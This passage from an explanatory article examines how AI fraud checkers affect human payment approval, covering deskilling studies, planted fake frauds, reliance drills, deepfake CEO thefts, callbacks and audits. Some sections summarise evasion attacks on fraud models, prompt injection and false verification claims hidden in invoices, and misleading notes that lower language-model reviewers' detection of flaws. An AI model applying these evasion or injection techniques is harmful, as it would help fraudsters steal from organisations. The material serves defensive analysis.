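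But Sánchez points out that the centres didn't adopt AI at a randomly chosen time, so the season, the mix of patients or an existing trend could explain some of the change. The researchers' own explanation is also partly about a loss of motivation, which isn't quite the same as losing the ability to recognise a growth. They suggest that continuous exposure to AI can leave doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, according to Scientific American.

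A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of colonoscopies in the three phases. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3% without it, but the difference between the first and last phases wasn't significant after adjustment for patient characteristics.

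The two studies measured different growths, and some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results also differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they worked without it for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The decline may therefore fade once people no longer have AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement isn't between rival research groups.

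In payments, the Polish arrangement is more like a sudden outage, and the Norwegian one is more like an organisation cancelling its software. An outage is more worrying because approvers would have no time to readjust. Colonoscopy software points out growths on the screen, so doctors still see them, whereas a payment filter hides the frauds it catches, which deprives approvers of practice as well as warnings.

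### Planting fake frauds

The usual remedy is to add fake targets. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which Becker and colleagues describe. The system adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Screeners learn immediately afterwards that the threat was fake, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take more training.

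More frequent targets seem to improve detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in 2007, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they also caused more false alarms. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, airport screeners in a later test examined five sets of bags, and only the fourth set contained many threats. Their detection improved in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

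Becker and colleagues scattered planted targets among the real searches instead of grouping them in a single burst. In the first experiment, 102 students each did two sessions of 250 real searches, 10% of which had a target. About half of the students also got 50 planted targets in one of their sessions. The planted targets helped students find more of the real ones, about as well as a single burst did, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A later experiment suggested that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common, and that feedback isn't essential.

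The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. Chen and Howe describe a starker case, in which a water bottle that appeared in 44% of searches did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. An organisation that plants badly spelled emails from unknown addresses may therefore mostly teach approvers to notice bad spelling. The planted requests would have to look like the frauds that get past the filter, such as a polite change of bank details from a familiar supplier.

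Reviewing planted requests also takes time that people could spend on real ones. Chen and Howe compared one reader who saw many planted targets with two readers who saw none, keeping the first readers' workload the same. In their more realistic experiment, which used simulated tumours, the single reader had more hits and more false alarms, but no better sensitivity. They couldn't recommend a clinical trial. In payments, a false alarm usually means a phone call, so extra suspicion may still be useful, but this result gives little reason to replace the second approver with planted requests.

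Those experiments used far more planted targets than a payment team could tolerate. The organisation in the example would have to plant about 97 fraudulent requests a month to make fraud 1% of what approvers see, but only seven to restore the rate they saw before the filter. If their catch rate then returned to 69%, a single approver would approve about 0.9 real fraudulent requests a month instead of 1.6. It is uncertain whether planting so few would work, because the experiments used so many more.

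### What simulated phishing adds

Many organisations already plant fake attacks by sending employees harmless imitations of scam emails, known as simulated phishing. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), employees received only one a month and no more than ten in a year. A manager with 500 payments a month who got one planted fraud a month would still see fraud twice as often as before the filter.

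Simulated phishing shows that training given right after a mistake can fail. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 campaigns that sent fake phishing emails to 19,341 employees of an American university between 2016 and 2020. Anyone who clicked the link immediately saw a training page. Of those who clicked in one campaign, 20% clicked again in the next one they received, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked.

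Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these and for earlier behaviour, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click followed by training raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. That is disappointing for a training programme, but everyone who clicked was sent to the training page, so the analysis can't show whether they would have clicked even more often without it.

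The type of training page seemed to matter. Pages that encouraged people to report suspicious emails, or that dealt with emotions and mental shortcuts, largely removed the tendency to click again. Employees who engaged with the page were still more likely to repeat the mistake than those who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues suspect that making a mistake without consequences can embolden people. A planted invoice should therefore probably end with the approver practising the right action, such as finding the supplier's old number and calling it.

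### Reliance drills

A fake email tests whether someone recognises a scam, but not whether they would question an AI checker that had approved it. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes planting mistakes in the AI's advice. An investigator chooses a mistake that matters but isn't too obvious, assesses the risk, runs the drill, repairs any harm and helps people who relied on the AI too much. A drill for a payment team could put a green "low risk" mark on a forged request, or let one through the filter.

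Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone. A fair drill therefore needs a comparison group that sees the same forgery without the green mark. If that group approves it too, the mistake is due to a convincing forgery rather than over-reliance.

Drills are still a proposal and need field trials. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that staff may become anxious about being tricked, start rejecting good advice, or turn to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. In some jobs, a planted mistake is too dangerous to use outside a training room. Drills are easier to run safely in payment approval because the organisation can block the fake payment at the final step, whatever the approvers decide, but it should test that block first.

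Drills would also make it possible to estimate one approval team's catch rate, which can't be done with only three real fraud cases a month. Seven planted requests a month add up to 84 in a year, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10 percentage points either way. The estimate would apply only to forgeries like the planted ones, and only while the drills continued, since the fake requests may be keeping the approvers suspicious.

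## Can fraudsters shape requests to pass the model?

A fraudster can alter a rejected invoice and send it again, or try it on another city, whereas the X-rays, emails and circuit boards in the earlier experiments did not change in response to the searchers. A model's catch rate on last year's fraud therefore predicts its catch rate this year only if fraudsters keep using the same methods.

An evasion attack shapes a request to get past a model, while a poisoning attack corrupts the data the model learns from. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) considers evasion particularly dangerous for fraud models. Fraudsters generally can't reach the training data, and even a large group would struggle to add enough transactions to influence a model that learns from a huge number every day. A city that trains its own small model has less of this protection. If it has confirmed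 only three frauds, a clerk who wrongly closes one flag as a false alarm can noticeably distort what the model learns.

### What fraudsters change

Fraudsters can adapt simply by staying under a known limit. If a city requires a senior manager's approval above $50,000, a fraudster can ask for $40,000. Dishonest employees split invoices for this reason long before AI. A learned model makes the trick less useful because it uses the amount together with other details of the payment.

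Fraudsters can also learn from what gets through. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) describe trying to send a typical scam email to a comparison group. Many email programs blocked it, so they made it gradually less suspicious until every program they tested accepted it. Many laboratory studies have examined this process, but it is hard to document in real losses, because an organisation that rejects one odd invoice and pays a more convincing one a month later has little reason to connect them.

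The best documented tactic is to imitate a supplier's normal invoices. A criminal who reads the salt company's mailbox knows its usual amounts, layout and timing, and AFP's respondents describe losses of this kind. These forgers were probably trying to fool people, but a model that has learned the supplier's normal pattern would also detect little unusual in the invoice apart from the new bank account.

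AI also makes it easier to fake supporting evidence, such as emails, voices and video. Losses from cloned voices and faces are well documented, but it is harder to tell whether a forger used AI to write an email or an invoice.

Finally, if a language model reads the invoice, a fraudster can include text meant to influence it. This might be an instruction to the model (prompt injection) or a false statement that somebody has already verified the account. The evidence for this tactic comes from laboratory tests, mostly on software code, and reports of the thefts described below don't mention it.

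### Cheaper forgeries

Heiding and colleagues tested AI-written phishing on 101 people, mainly students and others connected with universities. Their software searched the web for information about each person and used language models to write a personal email. Of the people who received one, 54% clicked the link, compared with 12% of those who received an ordinary scam email. The click rate was also 54% for emails written by human experts, and 56% for AI emails that a person had improved.

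Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. The participants had also signed up for targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click. And clicking a link is a much smaller step than changing a supplier's bank details.

The AI did no better than the human experts, so its main advantage was cost. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when criminals target large audiences. A fraudster who once carefully researched only big companies could now afford to research a small city the same way.

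Those language models are well out of date, and newer ones may write more persuasive emails. More recent figures measure incidents instead of clicks. In AFP's 2026 survey, 6% of respondents reported a confirmed incident involving a deepfake, but 40% didn't know whether they had experienced one. The true share could be much higher than 6%, or many of the unsure respondents may not have experienced one.

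The same technology can help defenders. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the result is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 15%. No one had written the phishing emails specifically to get past that model.

### Arup and Fideuram

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the UK. It said the company needed to make a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with what looked like the CFO and other colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, Fortune (2024) reports. Over a week, the employee sent HK$200 million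 ($25.6 million) to five bank accounts in 15 transfers. Jagtiani and colleagues give the loss as HK$25 million, apparently because they confused the two currencies.

The employee recalled that the fake CFO spent most of the call giving instructions and ended it in a hurry, according to The Standard. The fraudsters also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to seem more credible.

The employee checked the request by joining a call that the fraudsters had arranged. These reports don't mention an AI checker or explain what a second approver did, if there was one. Arup said the fraudsters hadn't compromised any of its internal systems, which is probably true because the fraud didn't require it.

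The best-documented case since then is at Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo. In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message, apparently from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas deal. A caller then confirmed the request in the cloned voice of a senior lawyer. Fideuram sent €95 million abroad, mainly to China and Hong Kong, and about €36 million is still missing, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). The account comes from unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment.

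Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which draws on the Corriere della Sera newspaper, reports that the chairman knew the lawyer personally and recognised the voice. The amount was normal for such deals, at a bank that manages €450 billion. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm supplied the account details, and the chairman then asked the finance director to make the transfers.

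The finance director therefore received an instruction from the real chairman. A second person was involved, but couldn't see the deception because it had happened one step earlier. Fideuram noticed irregularities soon after the money left, and a bank in China quickly returned €40 million. Neither report says whether a model had scored the transfers beforehand. A model that relied mainly on amounts might have passed them, while one that used data on the receiving accounts would have had a better chance of stopping them.

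US prosecutors describe a very similar method in an indictment unsealed in November 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announces charges against three men. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports that they allegedly impersonated chief executives, then lawyers supposedly working on the same deal, and took more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. The alleged victims include a bank, a mutual fund company and a financial technology company, all of which presumably had payment controls.

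One of the men allegedly kept a script called "Lawyer Call", with language meant to persuade employees not to discuss the deal with colleagues, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). If so, the fraudsters had adapted to the two-person rule by trying to stop the second person from asking questions. Extradition requests for all three men are pending.

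It is hard to say how common such thefts are. In June 2024, a Hong Kong legislator cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the first quarter, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*. The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* reports that the city's security chief told legislators the same day that there had been only three such scams since 2023. One involved online loan applications worth HK$200,000. More cases have come to light since, including two further Italian ones, of €24 million and €2 million, in il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026). Police counts miss unreported frauds, but they are less likely to include every fake face that a software company's filter has blocked.

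All these cases show fraudsters getting past people. Evidence that they can get past models comes mostly from researchers who attack the models themselves.

### How well attacks on fraud models work

The most relevant study, *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), altered fraudulent transactions so that a model would accept them, changing only details that a fraudster could edit. It then tried them on a fraud-detection system that a business was using, and 13.6% of the attacks succeeded.

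Laboratory attacks often do much better. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports success rates above 95% against every model it tested on a set of credit card applications, including some of the most advanced. The attack used only the models' decisions, not their inner workings. The two results come from different data and different attacks, so the gap between 13.6% and 95% doesn't show exactly how much harder a real system is to fool, but it suggests that laboratory figures are a poor predictor of how well attacks on payment systems would work.

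Researchers can often change things a criminal can't. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026) tested attacks on models that detect malicious network traffic. On one dataset, with the largest changes, attacks on XGBoost, a widely used model built from many decision trees, succeeded 65% of the time. Random changes of the same size succeeded 26% of the time, so part of the result reflects the model's sensitivity to changes of almost any kind. The attack could also alter every feature of a record, and according to the paper, some of the altered records may not correspond to traffic anyone could send.

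A fraudster can easily change the amount of a payment request or the wording of an email. It is much harder to change how long the city has been paying a supplier, or to make a week-old bank account look ten years old. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) argues that attacks should be judged by whether the fraudster can make the necessary changes within a budget and still gain from them. A fraudster who must cut a $40,000 request to $400 to get it past the model takes only $400 from the city.

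An attacker's access to the model also affects how hard it is to fool. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows exactly how the model works, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit requests and see what happens. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) compared the two on models that classify pictures. Both kinds of attack eventually succeeded in all 100 trials against each model. They usually needed several attempts, which give defenders a chance to notice the attack, and black-box attacks needed more than white-box ones.

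Even a 13.6% success rate is more worrying if a fraudster can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 13.6% chance of success, five attempts would give a 52% chance of getting at least one through. That is probably too pessimistic if all five go to the same city, because a careful organisation would investigate after the first one or two. But a fraudster could spread them across several organisations that use the same vendor's model, so that no single organisation would see the pattern. This is another argument for sharing information between banks.

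### What a clean score tells an approver

A request shaped to pass the model will often look normal to approvers as well, because both judge it partly by the supplier, the amount and the timing. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* also designed its altered transactions to be harder for human operators to notice. If nobody looks at a payment after the model passes it, the fraudster has to get past only the model.

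The fraudulent request may then arrive with a green "low risk" mark, and approvers may trust it because of the mark. Whether that trust is justified depends on how much fraudsters have adapted. In the earlier example of 10,000 payments, the software flags 7 of the 10 frauds, so about one in 3,300 unflagged payments is fraudulent. In that case, the absence of a flag is good evidence that a payment is legitimate.

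Now suppose that fraudsters learn to avoid all flags and the number of false alarms stays at 53. All 10 frauds are then among the 9,947 unflagged payments, so the chance that an unflagged payment is fraudulent is about one in 1,000, the same as before the organisation bought the software. These payments still get the same green mark, but it is now almost useless as evidence against fraud. An approver who trusts it as much as last year will underestimate the risk by a factor of more than three.

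This is worse than the prevalence effect alone. Approvers can reasonably become less suspicious when a filter makes fraud rarer, but here they are relying on a filter that has stopped working, and their screen doesn't show that it has.

### When one AI checker trusts another

A second AI checker is less likely to catch what the first one misses if it reads the first one's conclusions. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this in October with language models that looked for security flaws in code. Each model also received notes from another code-analysis tool, which the researchers sometimes falsified, either to report that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing one was missing (a false alarm).

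The study tested 11 model configurations from four vendors on 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions. Compared with true notes about the same part of the code, false assurances lowered one model's detection rate for real flaws by 11 percentage points, and lowered the rates of four of seven others by 13 to 19 points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. After a false alarm about a missing check, the models tended to look for the check and find it, but they were much less likely to question a note that everything was fine.

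Suppose a bank-account tool wrongly marks 20% of fraudulent accounts as "verified", and a language model reading the payment requests would catch 80% of those frauds if it didn't see that label. Together they would miss 4% of fraud. If seeing the label cut the model's catch rate by 19 points, to 61%, a fraudster who got past the tool would have a 39% chance of getting past the model instead of 20%, and the two together would miss 7.8% of fraud.

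Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. The instruction that worked best in early tests failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new data. Checking each note in a separate step, then showing the model which notes were wrong, raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. For another model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

Claims may be harder to check in payment approval. The code models could have checked every claim against the evidence in front of them, but a language model that reads only an invoice can't tell whether somebody has verified the bank account. It needs access to the bank's records or to a person who will phone the supplier.

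Checklists may also make a model too ready to approve. In a small preliminary test by Liu and Gao, a model judged 10 of 30 pairs of functions correctly by itself, but only five or six when it had to work through a list of safety checks, because it was more inclined to declare the code safe once it had finished the list. With 30 pairs, the drop could easily be chance. Still, a model or an approver might become too comfortable after the purchase order, invoice and delivery record have all matched.

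Fraudsters could try to write false assurances into the documents they submit. Liu and Gao summarise mixed results from tests on code. In one study, carefully refined descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real flaws from AI reviewers, though crude attempts could backfire by arousing suspicion. Another found that misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models across 100 samples. A third found that separating the code from comments the model couldn't verify protected the model better than telling it to distrust them.

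For payments, the equivalent protection would be to give the checker only the amount, account number and supplier from the invoice. That would remove most opportunities to influence the checker, but it would also prevent it from noticing an odd phrase in the email, which is one of the main reasons to use a language model.

### What raises a fraudster's costs

No defence has to stop every attack, since a fraudster will eventually give up if attacks cost more than they bring in. If an attack succeeds with probability s and steals an amount L, it is worth making only when its cost is below

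s × L

At the 13.6% success rate, the forged $40,000 salt invoice brings in $5,440 on average. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a Europol report that criminals were willing to pay $16,000 for a custom deepfake, which would lose money on that invoice. The same deepfake could be a very good investment against Arup, because a one in 1,600 chance of stealing $25.6 million would cover its cost. Fraudsters will therefore tend to use expensive methods on large payments, at least until the methods become cheaper.

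Retraining the model shortens the time a fraudster can reuse a successful forgery. But the model can't learn from a fraud until somebody discovers it. Suppose a supplier complains 45 days after a missed payment, and the organisation retrains its model once a month. The fraudster has about 60 days on average before the model learns from the case. Retraining every day would shorten that to about 45 days, so phoning suppliers sooner to ask whether they have been paid might help more than retraining more often. A single confirmed case also may not change the model much.

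Keeping thresholds secret takes little effort and is probably worthwhile. At an AFP webinar, Chris Ward of Truist advised against pasting fraud procedures into public AI tools. But secrecy doesn't help much against an insider, or against someone reading a supplier's mailbox who can see which invoices prompted questions from the city. Fraudsters can also learn about a secret threshold from what gets through, although this takes time and puts their bank accounts at risk.

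Varying the checks at random is more robust. Suppose the organisation phones the supplier about a random 5% of unflagged payments, and each call costs $20 and always exposes the fraud if there is one. It makes about 500 calls a month, costing about $10,000. If 3 frauds of $40,000 get past the model each month, the calls save only $6,000 on average, ignoring any frauds that approvers would have caught anyway. If fraudsters have adapted and all 10 get past, the calls save $20,000. In this example, random checks cost more than they save while the model is working, but they are one of the few ways to find out that it has stopped.

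They do little to deter a single attempt. A fraudster who can always get past the model still keeps an average of $38,000 from each $40,000 invoice. But someone who tries the same method 14 times has about an even chance of being exposed at least once, which would give the organisation a confirmed case to investigate and learn from.

Checking through a channel that the requester doesn't control should hinder fraudsters much more. If the city phones the salt company on the number it already had, a perfect invoice and a cloned voice are no longer enough. The fraudster also has to intercept the call, recruit someone at the company, or trick the clerk into using a different number. This helps even when the forgery has gotten past both the model and the approvers.

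How well a check protects against fraud depends on who chooses the channel. Sumit Advani, a former treasurer who spoke at the AFP webinar, described a company that required new suppliers to confirm their bank details on a recorded video call after someone used a deepfake to request a wire over Slack. The recording could help investigators later, but Arup's employee was deceived despite a video call. A video call offers limited protection if the supposed supplier sends the invitation and nobody has met the person on the screen.

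The check also has to reach the person who supposedly made the original request. At Fideuram, the finance director could have phoned the chairman, but the chairman believed the transfers were genuine and would have confirmed them. The useful call would have been from the chairman to Intesa's chief executive, on a number the chairman already had.

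## Which arrangements keep human checking effective

An approver who phones the supplier gets evidence that a forger can't easily fake. Organisations can also protect human checking by changing when approvers see a model's score, how much of it they see, and what happens to payments that nobody questions. People who disagree about whether AI checkers help could still agree on most of these changes, though some have much stronger evidence behind them than others.

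### Decide before seeing the score

One option is to hide the AI's score until the approver has recorded a decision. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, helped by a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One design made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third made them click to see it. The ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

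When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with forcing. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs, 27% with forcing and 49% with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Overall accuracy was about the same with and without forcing, so people presumably also rejected more good advice. That would be a good trade in payment approval, where doubting a correct "low risk" mark usually means only an extra phone call.

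The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short delay. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that lets approvers choose their favourite screen may get a less effective one. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. But other people improved almost as much at picking the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 9% to 26%.

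Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three of them failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may also do little good if people can change their decision afterward. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged three criminal cases from witness statements, with an AI that was wrong about the last one. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's advice, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. The first group then saw the wrong advice and could respond to it, and only 43% gave the right final verdict, not significantly better than the 34% of the other group who were right when responding to the same advice. Few people adopted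 the AI's verdict outright, and more moved to a "medium" probability of guilt.

An approver who was suspicious of the salt company's new account might similarly start to doubt that suspicion on seeing a green mark. A query recorded before the score appears should therefore lead to a callback, even if the approver no longer thinks it necessary.

Experts may have the opposite problem. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists, eight of whom diagnosed each X-ray before seeing the AI's findings. Those eight changed only 5% of the judgments that the AI disagreed with. They were about as accurate as the radiologists who saw the AI's findings immediately (90% and 91%), but said the AI was useful on fewer images (17% against 36%). They also seemed less likely to want a second opinion about a problem that the AI hadn't flagged (6% against 11%). That difference could easily be chance,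 but it is a reason to have the software send disagreements to somebody else instead of relying on approvers to ask for help.

Two other experiments varied when people received advice but did not test the main danger, a wrong green mark. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers. Those who could try each puzzle before getting help from ChatGPT averaged 67% correct, compared with 49% for those who had its help from the start. But ChatGPT's answers were always right, and the first group seems to have done better partly because they consulted it about twice as often.

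*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 70 doctors, found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy between doctors who saw the AI's opinion first (85%) and those who saw it second (82%). The AI seemed to copy doctors' answers when it could read them, so an organisation that wants two independent opinions should run the model before giving it any staff comments.

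Approvers who decide before seeing the AI's result are probably less likely to approve a payment it has wrongly cleared, but their decisions may not be more accurate overall. The extra step seems worth the irritation for risky payments. If approvers had to do it for all 10,000 payments a month, they would probably start clicking through the first decision without checking the payment.

### Show less of the score

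Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested whether people decide better when they see less of a model's information. They recruited 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 loan applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. A decision was correct if the specialist approved a loan that the borrower had repaid on time or denied one that hadn't been.

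| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's full score, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

Specialists did best when they saw only whether the AI's score was above 50, and they decided about 7% faster than when they saw the full score. They were still less accurate than if they had always followed the AI, which would have been right in 82% of cases.

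Less information helped because the specialists gave their own judgment too much weight. A score of 55 did little to persuade a specialist who disliked an application, but "above 50" was more persuasive because it could also have meant 95. The simpler signal worked by making people follow the AI more often, which was right in this experiment because the specialists knew nothing that the AI didn't. In payment approval, an approver may know something the model doesn't, and the main worry is that people will follow the software too much, so the experiment is weak evidence for using a big green mark.

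Its lesson about thresholds is more useful. A threshold of 50 worked because both kinds of mistake cost the same. In payment approval, if a check costs c and always exposes a fraud that would lose L, it is worth making when the probability of fraud p satisfies

p > c / L

The earlier $20 check is worth its cost on a $40,000 invoice if the chance of fraud is above 0.05%, or one in 2,000. For a $400,000 invoice, the threshold is one in 20,000. A flag that appeared only when fraud was more likely than not would miss most of the payments worth checking. But a flag at one in 2,000 would appear on many honest invoices, and approvers might learn to ignore it.

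A better flag might give one fact the approver can check, such as "new bank account, no callback recorded". *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI only when checking its answer took less effort than doing the task alone. The fraud reviewers at the online shop got no measurable benefit from lists of model features, which are hard to check.

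Showing people the reasons behind a model's recommendation can also help. In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a field experiment in which some loan evaluators saw the main reasons for the model's recommendation. They didn't overrule it much more often, but they chose better cases to overrule, especially when the reasons seemed to contradict each other. The interview gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

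### Call a number already on file

West Bank (2026), a US bank, tells business customers who receive new account details for a long-standing payee to call the payee and confirm the change. The call adds evidence because the payee's answer depends on whether it has really changed banks, however convincing a forged email is.

Another look at the same screen adds much less. In the earlier example, with equal numbers of crude and tailored frauds, two approvers together missed 34%. A third approver who also missed 20% of the crude ones and 80% of the tailored ones would lower that to

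(0.2³ + 0.8³) / 2 = 26%

Suppose instead that somebody makes a callback, and that it fails to expose 10% of frauds of either kind. The two approvers and the callback would together miss only 3.4% of frauds, or about 19% if staff skipped or botched half of the calls. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that staff are no more likely to skip the call when the forgery is good. That assumption could fail, because a fraudster who writes "we need this today" is trying to get staff to skip the call. The software should therefore refuse the new account until someone has recorded a call.

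To verify a request, the clerk has to call a phone number that was on file before the request arrived. A source in the Journal of Accountancy article describes fraudsters who set up contact numbers answered by AI voice agents, so a clerk who dials the number on a forged invoice may reach a convincing imitation of an accounts department. A fraudster could also ask the city to update the salt company's phone number in March and its bank account in April. Changes to phone numbers therefore need the same protection as changes to bank accounts.

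The wording of the call probably matters too. A busy person can easily say yes to "Can you confirm the account ending in 4417?", much as in the primed checks between nurses. Asking the supplier to read out its account number is safer. This is a judgement, and most of the case for callbacks also rests on reasoning and treasury staff's experience more than on experiments.

### Audit a random sample of cleared payments

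Random checks of unflagged payments can reveal that a model has stopped working and help an organisation decide how much to let the model do alone. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes a framework that lets software approve payments by itself only while recent audits support this.

The organisation first sets a limit on the share of automatically approved payments that may be fraudulent. Reviewers check a random sample, and the framework calculates a cautious upper estimate of the fraud rate for each range of scores. It then adds an allowance for what may have changed since the audited payments were made. The software may approve a range of scores only if

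U + (R × t) ≤ A

where U is the upper estimate, R is the fastest rise in the fraud rate that the organisation wants to allow for, t is the average age of the audit evidence, and A is the limit. Everything else goes to a person.

In one example from online purchases, 6,643 audits with an average age of 15 days found 85 frauds, or 1.3%. The upper estimate of the fraud rate was 1.91%, below the 2% limit, so the software could approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 purchases. People reviewed the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones. But this assumed that the fraud rate wasn't rising. Allowing for a rise of 0.01 percentage points a day would have added 0.15 points, raising the upper estimate to 2.06% and putting the range of scores it covered over the limit.

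Audits also take up reviewer time that automation is meant to save. On the same data, people had to review 27% of purchases when the audit rate was 5%, 23% when it was 10%, and 38% when it was 30%. The 5% rate gave the software too little evidence to approve many purchases by itself, while at 30% the audits made up most of the work.

Deng proves that past audits can't guarantee today's fraud rate without some assumption about how fast that rate can change. This matters a great deal when fraudsters can switch methods overnight. The audits were simulated on public datasets that already contained the answers, whereas a good forgery could fool a real reviewer. In a failed stress test on bank account applications, a large allowance for change should have sent every application back to people, but the software kept handling 99% of them.

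The framework suits banks better than cities. Suppose the organisation in the earlier example wants 95% confidence that less than 0.05% of its unflagged payments are fraudulent, the rate at which a $20 check pays for itself. Even if the audits found no fraud at all, it would need

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0005) ≈ 5,990

of them. At about 500 a month, that would take a year and cost roughly $120,000, and by then much of the evidence would be old. The true rate in the example is 3 in 9,940, so there is only about a 16% chance that so many audits would find no fraud. A small organisation can still use random audits as an alarm, but not to prove that its model is safe.

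### Can an AI be one of the two approvers?

The US Nacha fraud-monitoring rules mentioned earlier don't require a business to use two human approvers or stop it from using an AI in place of one. Businesses must review their fraud-monitoring procedures at least once a year, but the rules don't prescribe particular procedures, though the accompanying guidance suggests controls on changes to supplier payment details. According to PaymentsFirst, businesses don't have to screen every payment individually or do the monitoring before payments go out. The rules also leave liability unchanged, so a business can't assume that someone else will bear a loss because an AI approved the payment.

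A bank may require both approvers to be human. Under Busey's *Nacha Fraud Prevention Controls*, dual control requires "two individuals", so an AI can't be one of them. Alerus' *2026 ACH Fraud Monitoring Processes and Procedures Businesses* (2026) calls for "two levels of approval", and an AI could arguably provide one. An organisation should ask its bank before removing a human approver, because the wording of its agreement could matter after a loss.

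General guidance on internal control is flexible too. The best-known US framework, from a group of accounting and finance bodies called COSO, calls for separating duties, with alternative controls where that isn't practical. GAO's federal standards, which are adapted from it, do the same. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. Neither the COSO framework nor the Act sets a general rule that two humans must approve each payment. But a company that relies on a model as a control has to show that the model works and control who can change its threshold or its list of trusted suppliers. Otherwise, one employee with access to the settings could effectively hold both approvals.

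Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so the requirement probably doesn't cover a system that only checks supplier payments, though it might cover one that also monitors employees' behaviour.

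The Act originally applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, so a company with a high-risk system should check the current timetable. Article 14 also has a two-person rule for identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, and a software check can't replace either of theirs.

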